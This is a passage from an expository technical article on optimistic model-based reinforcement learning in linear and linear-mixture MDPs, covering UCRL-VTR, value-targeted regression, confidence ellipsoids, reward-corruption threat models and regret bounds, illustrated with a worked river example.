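# Optimistic model-based learners in linear Markov decision processes and how they respond to corrupted rewards

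## Sequential decisions with linear structure, and what corrupting a reward means

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm (the learner) learns by trial and error. It acts, sees what happens, and collects a numerical reward after each action. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, introduced UCRL-VTR, a learner that builds a model of its environment and explores by acting on the most favourable model consistent with its data. They proved that the total reward it loses while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

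The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the rewards, but in some applications people could. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) mentions click fraud in online advertising and fake ratings in recommender systems. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points to systems that take their rewards from human feedback. How much harm a false reward does depends on the mathematical structure of the environment and on what the tamperer is allowed to do.

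### Episodes, values and regret

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed number H of steps per episode. At step h the learner sees a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. After H steps the episode ends and a new one begins. Over K episodes the learner takes T = KH steps. Some authors, including Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, write T for the number of episodes instead, which matters when comparing formulas. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state and step.

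One example is a river with two banks and H = 2, a simplified variant of RiverSwim, a test environment that Ayoub and colleagues used in their experiments. Resting keeps the swimmer on the same bank and gives a reward of 0.2 on the near bank and 1 on the far bank. Swimming gives no reward. From the near bank, it takes the swimmer to the far bank with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves them where they were. Every episode starts on the near bank.

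The value function V of a policy gives the expected total reward from a state to the end of the episode. Q gives the same quantity when the learner first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Bellman equation ties the two together:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′), where the sum is over s′ and Vₕ(s) is the largest Qₕ(s, a) over actions a.

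All values are zero after the last step, so we can solve the equation backwards. At step 2 the swimmer should rest, which is worth 0.2 on the near bank and 1 on the far bank. At step 1, resting is worth 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and swimming is worth 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. So the best policy is to swim first and then rest.

Regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best policy's value and the value of the policy the learner used. A learner that always rests loses 0.28 per episode, or 280 over a thousand episodes. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, so its average loss per episode goes to zero, even if it swims and rests in the wrong proportions for a while.

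### Two kinds of linear structure

The river fits in a small table. Most environments of interest do not, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that without further structure the worst-case regret must grow with the square root of the number of states. Their way out is the linear MDP:

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μₕ(s′) and rₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ.

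Here φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, which the learner knows. The learner does not know the vector θₕ or the list μₕ of d measures, each of which spreads weight (possibly negative) over the next states. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a slightly narrower version in which each measure is a probability distribution.

The expected value of the next state is Σ φ(s, a) · μₕ(s′) V(s′), which equals φ(s, a) · [Σ μₕ(s′) V(s′)] because the features don't depend on s′. The bracketed vector doesn't depend on s or a, so adding the reward gives Qₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · wₕ for some unknown wₕ. This holds for every policy. A learner can therefore estimate d numbers per step without learning the transition probabilities, as LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, does.

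UCRL-VTR needs a different assumption for its sharpest guarantee, the linear mixture MDP:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ θⱼ Pⱼ(s′ | s, a), summing over j = 1, …, d.

The learner knows the d basis models Pⱼ but not the weights θⱼ. Ayoub and colleagues keep the same weights for the whole episode, while Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, let the weights change from step to step.

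Suppose the swimmer has two hydrological models of the river. A crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 in the calm model and 0.3 in the flood model. The true dynamics are an even mixture of the two, which recovers the success probability of 0.6. For swimming, the calm model predicts an expected next value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the flood model predicts 0.44. The true expected next value is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.68. In general, the expected next value is x · θ, where x contains the predictions of the d basis models. The learner can compute x, so only θ is unknown.

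Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs sound alike but give the learner nearly opposite information. In a linear MDP, the learner knows which state-action pairs behave alike but not where any of them lead. In a linear mixture MDP, it knows d complete transition models and lacks only the weights that combine them. With infinitely many states, the unknown measures of a linear MDP can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, as Jin and colleagues stress, whereas a linear mixture MDP has d unknown weights, or dH if the weights vary by step.

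*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020) shows that neither class contains the other, with an example in each direction. The paper works with discounted rewards instead of episodes and calls the mixture class "linear kernel MDPs". The first example is a mixture that is not a linear MDP. Its state s is a real number, and the i-th basis model is a bell curve centred at s + i, with a width that depends on the action. Because the curve moves with s, no finite set of state-action features multiplied by fixed measures can reproduce it. The second example is a linear MDP whose measures are unknown, so nobody can write down the basis models that a mixture requires.

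The second example depends on what the learner knows. If the learner knew the measures, the same environment would be a mixture. With enough dimensions, any finite MDP with bounded rewards fits both definitions. A linear MDP can use one feature for each state-action pair, and a mixture can use one basis model for each triple of state, action and next state. For the river, this gives d = 4 and d = 8, respectively.

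The classes also share a less trivial member, the bilinear model of Yang and Wang:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where the learner knows both feature maps and does not know the matrix M. Read as a mixture, each product of one entry of φ and one entry of ψ is a basis model and the entries of M are the weights, so d is the number of entries in M. Read as a linear MDP, Mψ supplies the unknown measures, provided the reward is linear in φ as well.

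This overlap matters because the best theory of attacks is for linear MDPs, while UCRL-VTR's guarantee is for linear mixture MDPs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues characterise when an attacker can steer every no-regret learner in a linear MDP to a chosen policy with little corruption. Their result applies directly to UCRL-VTR only in environments that belong to both classes, such as finite MDPs and the bilinear model. Environments like the sliding bell curves would need a separate argument.

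Another mismatch is that Ayoub and colleagues, like Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, assume the learner knows the reward function in advance. Such a learner ignores the rewards it receives, so an attacker achieves nothing by falsifying them. Ayoub and colleagues remark in a footnote that their results extend easily to unknown rewards. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) includes this extension in its definition of the mixture model, where the reward is also linear in known features, with the same unknown weights as the transitions. Any discussion of poisoning UCRL-VTR is therefore about a version of the algorithm that estimates rewards from data, and the conclusions can depend on which version.

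### Ridge regression and the confidence ellipsoid

Both kinds of learner face the same statistical task. They see inputs x and noisy outputs y = x · θ⋆ + noise, and want the unknown θ⋆. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimises

Σ (xᵢ · θ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖².

The sum measures how well the estimate fits the data. The term with λ shrinks the estimate towards zero, which keeps the solution unique even when the inputs don't cover every direction. The solution is θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, where the matrix Λ = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ records which inputs the learner has tried and how often.

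The river shows why the directions matter. When the swimmer rests on the near bank, both models predict the next value 0.2, so x = (0.2, 0.2), and the observed next value is always 0.2. However often this happens, it only confirms that the two weights sum to one. Swimming has x = (0.92, 0.44) and an outcome of 1 or 0.2, and it alone can tell calm water from flood. (UCRL-VTR does not have the exact values 1 and 0.2 to regress on. It uses its own current value estimates.)

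A confidence ellipsoid turns this into a region that contains θ⋆ with high probability:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

The confidence set is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions the learner has tried often and wide elsewhere. After 100 swims and no other actions, with λ = 1, the ellipse for the two weights is about ten times narrower along (0.92, 0.44) than perpendicular to it.

β is hard to choose because the learner picks each input based on past outputs. Classical formulas for fixed inputs therefore don't apply, and according to Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, several earlier papers got this wrong. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) includes a two-dimensional example, due to de la Peña and colleagues, in which each input depends on the average of past noise. The estimation error, measured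 in the ellipsoid's units, then grows like √(log t) after t observations, so it eventually exceeds any constant radius.

The repair that most later work uses is the 2011 theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ⋆ lies in the ellipsoid at all times simultaneously if

β = R √(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ B,

where R is the scale of the noise, L bounds the length of the inputs and B bounds the length of θ⋆. The radius grows only with the square root of a logarithm. The theorem allows the inputs to depend on the past in any way at all, but it requires noise that averages to zero given that past. An adversary's change to y need not average to zero, and the theorem offers no protection against one that does not.

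### Who falsifies what, and how to count it

In the threat model of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues the attacker sits between the environment and the learner. At each step the attacker sees the state, the learner's action and the true reward r, and then passes on a reward r̂ of their choosing. The learner sees only r̂. The attacker leaves the states alone. The corruption level is the total size of the changes,

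C = Σ |r − r̂|, summing over all steps of all episodes.

Suppose the attacker wants the swimmer to always rest on the near bank, and so reports a reward of 0.2 instead of 1 for resting on the far bank. Swimming first now looks worth 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.2, compared with 0.4 for resting. Over 1,000 episodes, suppose the learner tries swimming 100 times, reaches the far bank in 60 of them, and rests on the near bank in the other 900 episodes. The attacker changes the reward by 0.8 each time the learner reaches the far bank and changes nothing when it rests on the near bank, so C = 60 × 0.8 = 48.

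The same attack would have a quite different corruption level under other papers' definitions. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), the adversary decides before each episode whether to replace the whole MDP, including its transitions, and C is the number of episodes in which it does so. The far bank is falsified in all 1,000 episodes, so C is 1,000. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the size of the change instead of counting corrupted episodes, and also considers adversaries who act after seeing the learner's policy or even its individual actions.

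Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure the corruption in each episode by the largest change at any state and action, including those the learner doesn't visit. That gives 0.8 per episode and 800 in total. They also use a root-mean-square total, √(K Σ cₖ²), where cₖ is the corruption in episode k. This is also 800 for a steady attack, but it exceeds the ordinary total when the attack is concentrated in fewer episodes. For example, an attack confined to 250 of the 1,000 episodes has an ordinary total of 200 and a root-mean-square total of 400. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) gives its error bound in terms of the fraction of corrupted rewards, which here is 60 out of 2,000, or 3%.

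Whether the attack is small or large depends on which guarantee is being considered. A regret bound of the form √K + C is informative when C is 48 but uninformative when C is 800, because the best policy earns only 680 over all thousand episodes. Two theorems with the same formula can therefore protect against very different attacks.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference between a strong and a weak adversary in linear bandits, which are linear MDPs with a single state and a single step, is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is measured. A strong adversary sees the learner's action before choosing the corruption, while a weak one must commit beforehand. The measure for a strong adversary, C, sums the changes on the actions the learner actually took. For a weak adversary, C∞ sums each round's maximum change over all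 actions. C∞ is never smaller than C, but each unit of it adds less regret. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret over T rounds is d√T + dC against a strong adversary and d√T + √d C∞ against a weak one.

The smaller factor √d is available only to learners that randomise. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can predict its action and plan a change for that action alone, which makes C∞ equal to C. UCRL-VTR takes the action with the highest estimated value, without randomising, so an adversary with access to its data and code could presumably also predict its action, and having the adversary move first would then offer little protection.

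### Three problems with one vocabulary

The literature uses "adversary" and "regret" in three different problems, and a theorem proved for one does not necessarily hold for another. The river log (1,000 episodes, 100 swims, and an apparent reward of 0.2 at the far bank) gets a different score in each problem.

The goal of *corruption-robust learning* is to do well on the true rewards while seeing false ones. Wei and colleagues accordingly define regret in the uncorrupted environment. The learner did badly by this measure, because each of its 900 episodes of resting added 0.28 to its regret, for a total of 252. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* uses a slightly different definition, comparing the learner with a benchmark computed with knowledge of each episode's possibly corrupted MDP. In that paper C counts corrupted episodes, so the two definitions differ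 by at most H per unit of C.

In *targeted reward poisoning*, the attacker aims to make the learner follow a particular target policy and does not care about the learner's regret as such. In the example, the attacker got near-bank resting in 900 of 1,000 episodes with a total corruption of 48. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require more than a good ratio in one run. They call an environment attackable for a given target policy if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing fraction of episodes, with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

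In *adversarial MDPs*, an adversary picks a new reward function every episode, and those rewards are the real ones. Regret is usually measured against the best single policy in hindsight. If the far bank truly gives a reward of 0.2, resting is correct, and the learner's only mistakes are its 100 swims, each of which adds 0.2 to its regret, for a total of 20.

The same behaviour scores 20 on one problem and 252 on the other, so a strong theorem about adversarial MDPs is weak evidence of robustness to falsified rewards. Wei and colleagues note that algorithms can handle adversarially chosen rewards with almost no loss of performance, but this does not mean that false rewards are nearly harmless. The two problems are linked, because if the falsification shifts every policy's value by at most cₖ in episode k, the regret on true rewards exceeds the regret on observed rewards by at most 2 Σ cₖ.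 But Σ cₖ is the large count, which came to 800, so the bound is 20 + 1,600 = 1,620, which is uninformative when the thousand episodes are worth only 680 in total.

Di and Gu study linear bandits in which both problems occur together: an adversary chooses the real rewards each round and then also corrupts the one the learner observes. They give two reasons why existing theory can't handle this by treating the corruption as part of the choice of rewards. First, the corruption can depend on the action the learner has just taken, so no reward vector fixed beforehand reproduces what the learner sees. Second, regret is still measured on the clean rewards.

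## Learning the dynamics by predicting values

The Bellman equation uses the transition probabilities only to compute the expected value of the next state. Two models of the river can differ in every probability and still lead to the same decision, as long as they give the same expected value. Value-targeted regression, the "VTR" in UCRL-VTR, therefore fits the transition model to the values of the states the learner reaches rather than to the states themselves.

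Ayoub and colleagues give three reasons for learning a model this way. The fit concentrates on the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task. Predicting one number is also easier than predicting a distribution over states, especially when the states are high-dimensional. Finally, errors in this number bound the reward the learner loses. If the true model is in the learner's set of plausible models, the reward lost in an episode is at most a sum over the steps taken, plus noise that averages out. Each term in the sum is the difference between the expected next value under the learner's model and under the true one.

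Learning the dynamics by predicting values raises two worries. The model might never become good enough, because it is fitted to values from a learner that doesn't yet know its environment. The learner also discards information by ignoring which state it reached.

### The loss and the confidence set

At the start of episode k, the learner has a value function Vᵏₕ for every step h, and Vᵏ is zero after the last step. It then proceeds as follows.

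1. In state s at step h, it takes action a and reaches a state s′.
2. It records the number y = Vᵏₕ₊₁(s′), its own current estimate of what s′ is worth.
3. After the episode, it looks for the model that would have predicted all the recorded numbers best.

A model P predicts the average of the value function over the next states, (PV)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The learner picks the model P̂ that minimises

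Σ [(P Vⁱₕ₊₁)(sⁱₕ, aⁱₕ) − yⁱₕ]², summing over all steps h of all episodes i so far.

The learner stores each transition with the value function it held at the time. The last step of an episode gives no information about the dynamics, because every state has value zero afterwards.

One best model isn't enough for a learner that explores by optimism. It needs the set of all models that the data leave plausible, and Ayoub and colleagues define this set by comparing predictions with those of P̂:

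Σ [(P Vⁱₕ₊₁)(sⁱₕ, aⁱₕ) − (P̂ Vⁱₕ₊₁)(sⁱₕ, aⁱₕ)]² ≤ βₖ².

A model with quite different probabilities from P̂ stays in the set if it predicts similar values on the transitions seen so far.

The threshold depends on how rich the class of models is. Let N be the number of models needed to approximate the predictions of every model in the class to within α. The true model then stays in the set after every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

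βₖ² = 2H² log(2N/δ) + 2H(kH − 1)α [2 + √log(4kH(kH − 1)/δ)].

The first term accounts for choosing among N candidates when the values can be as large as H. The second accounts for the approximation, and with α = 1/(KH) it is at most about H times the square root of a logarithm. For a mixture of d basis models, log N is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, so βₖ grows like H√d.

### The linear case

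For a linear mixture MDP the problem becomes the ridge regression of the previous section. The j-th entry of the input x is the expected next value under the j-th basis model,

xⱼ = Σ Pⱼ(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over s′,

and the model with weights θ predicts x · θ. The learner keeps running totals of the matrix Λ and the vector b = Σ yx, which give its estimate θ̂ = Λ⁻¹b. The sum that defines the confidence set turns into (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ xxᵀ)(θ − θ̂), which is the expression for the confidence ellipsoid without the small λI term.

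In their experiments Ayoub and colleagues use the ellipsoid instead of the general set, because it is much tighter. Its radius is

β = √λ B + (H/2) √(2 log(1/δ) + log(det Λ / λᵈ)),

where B again bounds the length of θ⋆. The determinant of Λ measures how much the learner has seen in all directions together. They shrink the radius a little further by replacing H with the number of steps left, since no state can be worth more than the reward still to come.

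Ayoub and colleagues use the same weights at every step, so they fit one regression to all transitions. Zhou and colleagues let the weights vary between steps, so they fit a separate regression for each step, and each episode adds one observation to each regression.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose the river has a sandbar in the middle. A swim from the near bank now ends on the near bank, the sandbar or the far bank, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the calm model and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the flood model. The true model is again an even mixture of the two, so θ⋆ = (0.5, 0.5) and the true probabilities are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Episodes are longer than before, and the learner currently values the three places at 0, 1 and 2.

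The calm model predicts 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5 for a swim and the flood model predicts 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, so x = (1.5, 0.5). The learner has no data yet and uses λ = 1. The swimmer reaches the far bank, which gives y = 2. The update is

Λ = I + xxᵀ = [3.25, 0.75; 0.75, 1.25], b = 2x = (3, 1), θ̂ = Λ⁻¹b ≈ (0.86, 0.29).

For the same swim, the fitted model now predicts 1.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 1.43, while the correct answer is 1. The weights add up to 1.14 because ridge regression doesn't force them to sum to one.

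By the next episode the learner has lowered its value for the far bank to 1, so the three places are worth 0, 1 and 1. The same swim from the same bank now has x = (0.9, 0.4). This time the current carries the swimmer back to the near bank, and y = 0. The vector b stays as it was, and

Λ = [4.06, 1.11; 1.11, 1.41], θ̂ ≈ (0.69, 0.16).

With the original values, this model would predict about 1.12 for the swim, which is closer to the truth. With the new values, landing on the sandbar and landing on the far bank both give y = 1, so the regression no longer distinguishes them.

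### Why moving targets do no harm

The first observation stays in the data with its target of 2, although the learner no longer values the far bank at 2. The target doesn't need correcting, as an outdated label would in ordinary supervised learning, because x changed along with y. Both swims are noisy measurements of the same θ⋆. On the first swim, the true expected target was 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The actual target was 1 above this with probability 0.35, 1 below it with probability 0.35, and equal to it otherwise, so the error averages to zero. On the second swim, the expected target was 0.65. The error was −0.65 with probability 0.35 and +0.35 with probability 0.65, which also averages to zero.

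In general,

E[y | past, s, a] = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = x · θ⋆.

This is true for any value function V, however wrong, provided that V is fixed before the environment draws s′. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, call such value functions "non-anticipatory". Suppose instead that the learner waited to see where the swimmer landed, then assigned that place a value of 2 and the others a value of 0. The target would always be 2, while the true expected value would be 0.7 or 0.6, depending on the place. Every error would be positive, so the errors would not average out with more data.

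Targets lie between 0 and H, so by Hoeffding's lemma the noise has scale R = H/2. Each entry of x is at most H in size, so x has length at most L = H√d. With these two constants, we can apply the self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which measures the accumulated noise Σ (y − x · θ⋆)x against the matrix Λ built up from the inputs. The first concern of Ayoub and colleagues was that imperfect values would spoil the model. This argument resolves half of that concern, because bad values do not bias the regression.

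They can still make it uninformative. If the learner gives all three places the value 1, then x = (1, 1) and y = 1 after every swim, and it learns nothing about whether the river is calm. Zhang and Sinclair note that the regression is valid for any non-anticipatory values, but that the regret guarantee depends on the optimistic values UCRL-VTR uses. Their own algorithm extends UCRL-VTR with data logged in advance, possibly from a slightly different environment. Logged data adds no regret, so the learner can choose value functions for it solely to make the inputs cover as many directions as possible.

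Some targets are also noisier than others. The variance was 0.7 for the first swim and about 0.23 for the second, so the second observation should get roughly three times the weight. Plain ridge regression weights them equally, but the UCRL-VTR⁺ algorithm of Zhou and colleagues divides each squared error by the target's estimated variance. They prove a concentration bound whose radius grows like σ√d + R, compared with R√d before, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In their setting, σ is about √H and R is about H, so the radius falls from H√d to about √(dH) + H.

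Variance matters in the same way in multinomial logistic MDPs, where the transition probabilities come from exponentiating linear scores and normalising them. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) proves upper and lower regret bounds that match up to logarithmic factors and scale with how much the optimal value of the next state varies along the learner's path. Mistakes about the transition probabilities matter little when the likely next states all have about the same value.

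### Counting next states instead

UCRL, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, learns a model in the older way, by counting how often each next state follows each state and action. It uses the resulting fractions as estimated probabilities and puts confidence intervals around them. After 100 swims it would have three counts, one for each place, and it would keep refining all three even if the differences between the places didn't affect any decision.

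In a small tabular problem with S states and A actions, value-targeted regression has as many parameters as UCRL, because the mixture has d = S²A weights, one for each probability that UCRL estimates. But it needs less exploration, because it only has to learn the combinations of weights that its value functions use. Ayoub and colleagues built an environment, WideTree, in which most of the dynamics are irrelevant to the reward. UCRL-VTR quickly found a good policy there while its transition model remained poor.

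Their second worry, about discarded information, is harder to dismiss. In the example, a swim ends on the sandbar with probability 0.3 in both basis models, so this outcome gives a statistician comparing likelihoods no evidence about which model is right. Under the first set of values, value-targeted regression treats the same outcome as a target of 1 and pulls the estimate towards an even mixture. That happens to be the truth here, but the pull would be the same if it weren't. This noise averages out over many swims, though a likelihood fit would never have had it.

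Ayoub and colleagues conjecture that also fitting the observations brings little or no benefit in the worst case, but leave open the possibility that doing both could help in particular environments. When they combined the two, using whichever confidence bound was tighter, the results were very similar to those of UCRL-VTR alone. However, their test environments were small, and some were chosen to favour value targets.

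### LSVI-UCB's single regression

LSVI-UCB also regresses on values, but it has no transition model. At each step h, Jin and colleagues have it choose the weights w that minimise

Σ [φ(sⁱₕ, aⁱₕ) · w − rⁱₕ − maxₐ Qₕ₊₁(sⁱₕ₊₁, a)]² + λ‖w‖², summing over past episodes i.

LSVI-UCB estimates Q directly by regressing on the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In the two-bank river, resting on the near bank is worth 0.4 at the first step, with 0.2 from the reward and 0.2 from the next state's value. LSVI-UCB learns only the total, so a falsified reward directly changes the target of its only regression. UCRL-VTR's transition regression has no reward term. If the rewards are unknown, a second regression estimates them, and they affect the transition regression only through the value functions.

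The two algorithms also treat old data differently, as *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) shows by presenting them side by side. UCRL-VTR computes each target once and keeps it, but LSVI-UCB must recompute all its old targets in every episode, using its latest Q, because its inputs φ(s, a) don't contain the value function. If the far bank's value fell from 2 to 1, old targets of 2 would be wrong for the new Q, and no change in the input would compensate.

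This revision breaks the mean-zero argument. The learner fitted its latest Q to data that include what happened after each old transition, so the value function now depends on the state that the transition reached. It is a milder version of the learner who waited to see where the swimmer landed. A proof for LSVI-UCB therefore has to control the error for all the value functions that the algorithm could have produced, and the confidence radius pays for it. In the analysis of He and colleagues, the radius is proportional to dH for LSVI-UCB and to √d H for UCRL-VTR, ignoring logarithms. (The two dimensions d count different things, so this doesn't make one algorithm better than the other on a given problem.)

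UCRL-VTR can discard each observation after adding it to Λ and b. The memory LSVI-UCB needs grows with the total number of steps, according to Jin and colleagues. But UCRL-VTR must compute d expected values for every input, which can take a lot of computation when there are many possible next states. Zhou and colleagues assume that the learner has a subroutine that either computes these expected values or draws samples from the basis models.

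### MuZero and other value-aware models

The same idea appeared independently in MuZero, a deep-learning system that Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019. MuZero trains a neural network to predict values several steps ahead and plans by tree search in the learned model. It set a new state of the art on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, and it matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero uses neither a confidence set nor optimism. Ayoub and colleagues found value targets ineffective without optimistic exploration in their own tests, but they see no contradiction with MuZero's results because some environments need deliberate exploration and others don't.

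Research on "value-aware" models goes back to Farahmand and colleagues in 2017. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, their original loss measures a model's worst error in expected next value over a whole class of value functions. Farahmand's 2018 version uses only the learner's current value estimate, so it closely resembles the UCRL-VTR loss. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for the class of all functions with slope at most C, the worst squared error equals C² times the squared Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and it is zero only if they are identical. To predict well for every function in this class, a learner must therefore learn the full distribution. Value-aware learning saves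 effort when it targets a few value functions at a time.

UCRL-VTR compares each target with an exact average over the model's next states, whereas a stochastic neural model usually supplies a random sample. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that sampling adds the variance of the value under the model to the expected loss, so training favours models with too little randomness. In the sandbar river, with values 0, 1 and 2, the sampled loss has an expected size of 1.4 for the calm model, the flood model and every mixture of the two, so it can't be used to choose between them. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two samples from the model and subtracting an estimate of the variance.

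MuZero-style systems mostly avoid this by using deterministic models. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, there is always a deterministic model that gives the right expected next value, even in a random environment. For example, when the values are 0, 1 and 2, a model in which every swim ends on the sandbar correctly predicts an expected value of 1. If the values change to 0, 1 and 1, the model still predicts 1, but the right answer is 0.65. Such a model may therefore need relearning whenever the values change.

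In experiments on small random MDPs, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value errors except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On simulated humanoid control, it clearly improved the MuZero-style loss, which trains the model and the value function together. The effect was weaker on simulated dogs and when the loss trained only the model. Even with the correction and a perfect stochastic model, the MuZero-style loss can settle on the wrong value function. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and learning the values separately.

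## Optimistic planning, the exploration bonus and the regret guarantee

Value-targeted regression gives the learner a set of plausible models. To choose actions, UCRL-VTR plans as if the most favourable model in the set were true.

Suppose the learner in the two-bank river estimates only the probability p that a swim succeeds. It has crossed once in five attempts, so its best guess is 0.2, but with so little data, values up to about 0.7 are plausible. Swimming first is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and resting is worth 0.4. A learner that trusted its best guess would value swimming at 0.36 and rest. Resting reveals nothing about the current, so it might rest forever, even though the true p is 0.6 and swimming is worth 0.68. An optimistic learner uses p = 0.7, values swimming at 0.76, and swims. It earns what it expected if this favourable estimate is right. Otherwise, its swims produce evidence against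 the estimate, and it eventually switches to resting if resting is better.

### From a set of models to an action

In the algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues, the learner starts each episode by finding the model in its confidence set that gives the initial state the highest optimal value. It solves the Bellman equation backwards for that model and takes the action with the highest Q-value at every step. It updates the confidence set only after the episode ends.

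This search is computationally intractable in general, because one choice of model affects the value of every state at every step. Ayoub and colleagues expect tree search and randomised methods to approximate it well in many cases. For the bilinear model of Yang and Wang, they cite an existing method that runs in time polynomial in d.

Linear mixtures allow a cheaper version. The learner works backwards from the last step and picks the most favourable weights separately for each state and action. With an ellipsoid as the confidence set, this maximisation has a closed form. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every θ in the ellipsoid satisfies

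(θ − θ̂) · x ≤ √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂)) × √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) ≤ β √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x),

and some θ on the boundary attains the limit. The optimistic values are therefore

Qₕ(s, a) = min{H, rₕ(s, a) + x · θ̂ + β √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x)}, with Vₕ(s) the largest Qₕ(s, a) over actions a.

As before, x lists the expected values of Vₕ₊₁ under the d basis models. The last term, the exploration bonus, is the radius of the ellipsoid times the length of x measured with the inverse of the matrix Λ that records past inputs.

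In the river with the calm and flood models, swimming has x = (0.92, 0.44) and resting on the near bank has x = (0.2, 0.2). With λ = 1 and no data, the bonuses are 1.02β for swimming and 0.28β for resting. After 100 rests, the bonus for resting falls to 0.09β, but the bonus for swimming is still 0.47β. After 100 swims and no rests, both are about 0.10β, because the two inputs point in similar directions and the learner also learns about resting from each swim.

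Ayoub and colleagues ran this version in their experiments. Zhou and colleagues analyse it, as do He and colleagues. Its values may not correspond to any single model, since the weights can favour calm water for one action and a flood for another, but they are at least as optimistic as the values from the search over whole models. According to Zhou and colleagues, this extra optimism doesn't worsen the best achievable worst-case rate. It also doesn't bias the regression, because the regression is valid for any value function fixed in advance. The cap at H keeps the regression targets in the range assumed in deriving the radius β.

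Zhou and colleagues calculate the amount of computation needed when each feature is the product of a function of the next state and a function of the current state and action. Given their subroutine for averaging values over the basis models, this amount is polynomial in d and proportional to the number of actions and the number of steps T.

### Why the regret stays small

The proof for the bonus version assumes that the true weights θ⋆ lie in the ellipsoid in every episode, which the concentration theorem guarantees with high probability. The rest of the proof has three parts.

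The first part shows that the learner's values are never below the optimal values. After the last step, both are zero. Suppose Vₕ₊₁ is at least the optimal value in every state. The bonus makes the learner's prediction at least x · θ⋆, the true expected value of Vₕ₊₁, which is at least the expected optimal value of the next state. Adding the reward gives a Qₕ that is at least the optimal one, and the argument repeats back to step 1.

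As a result, the regret of an episode is at most the learner's estimate V₁ minus the true value of the policy it followed, a bound that does not involve the unknown best policy. In the river, the optimistic estimate was 0.76 and the true value of swimming is 0.68, so the regret is at most 0.08. The actual regret is zero, because swimming is optimal. If p had been 0.1, swimming would have been worth 0.28, and the true regret of 0.12 would have been well under the bound of 0.48.

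The second part splits this difference into steps. At step h, the learner's estimate and the true value of its policy contain the same reward, which cancels. What remains is the error in predicting the next value, plus the expected difference between estimate and truth at the next state. Replacing this expected difference by the difference at the state actually reached introduces an error that averages to zero. Going through all the steps gives

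regret of the episode ≤ Σ 2β √(xₕᵀΛ⁻¹xₕ) + Σ ξₕ, summing over the steps.

The factor 2 is there because the estimate θ̂ can be off by one bonus and the learner adds another. The mean-zero errors ξₕ are each at most H in size, and there are K(H − 1) of them, so with probability at least 1 − δ their sum is at most H√(2K(H − 1) log(1/δ)). This bound is of order √(H³K) and doesn't depend on d.

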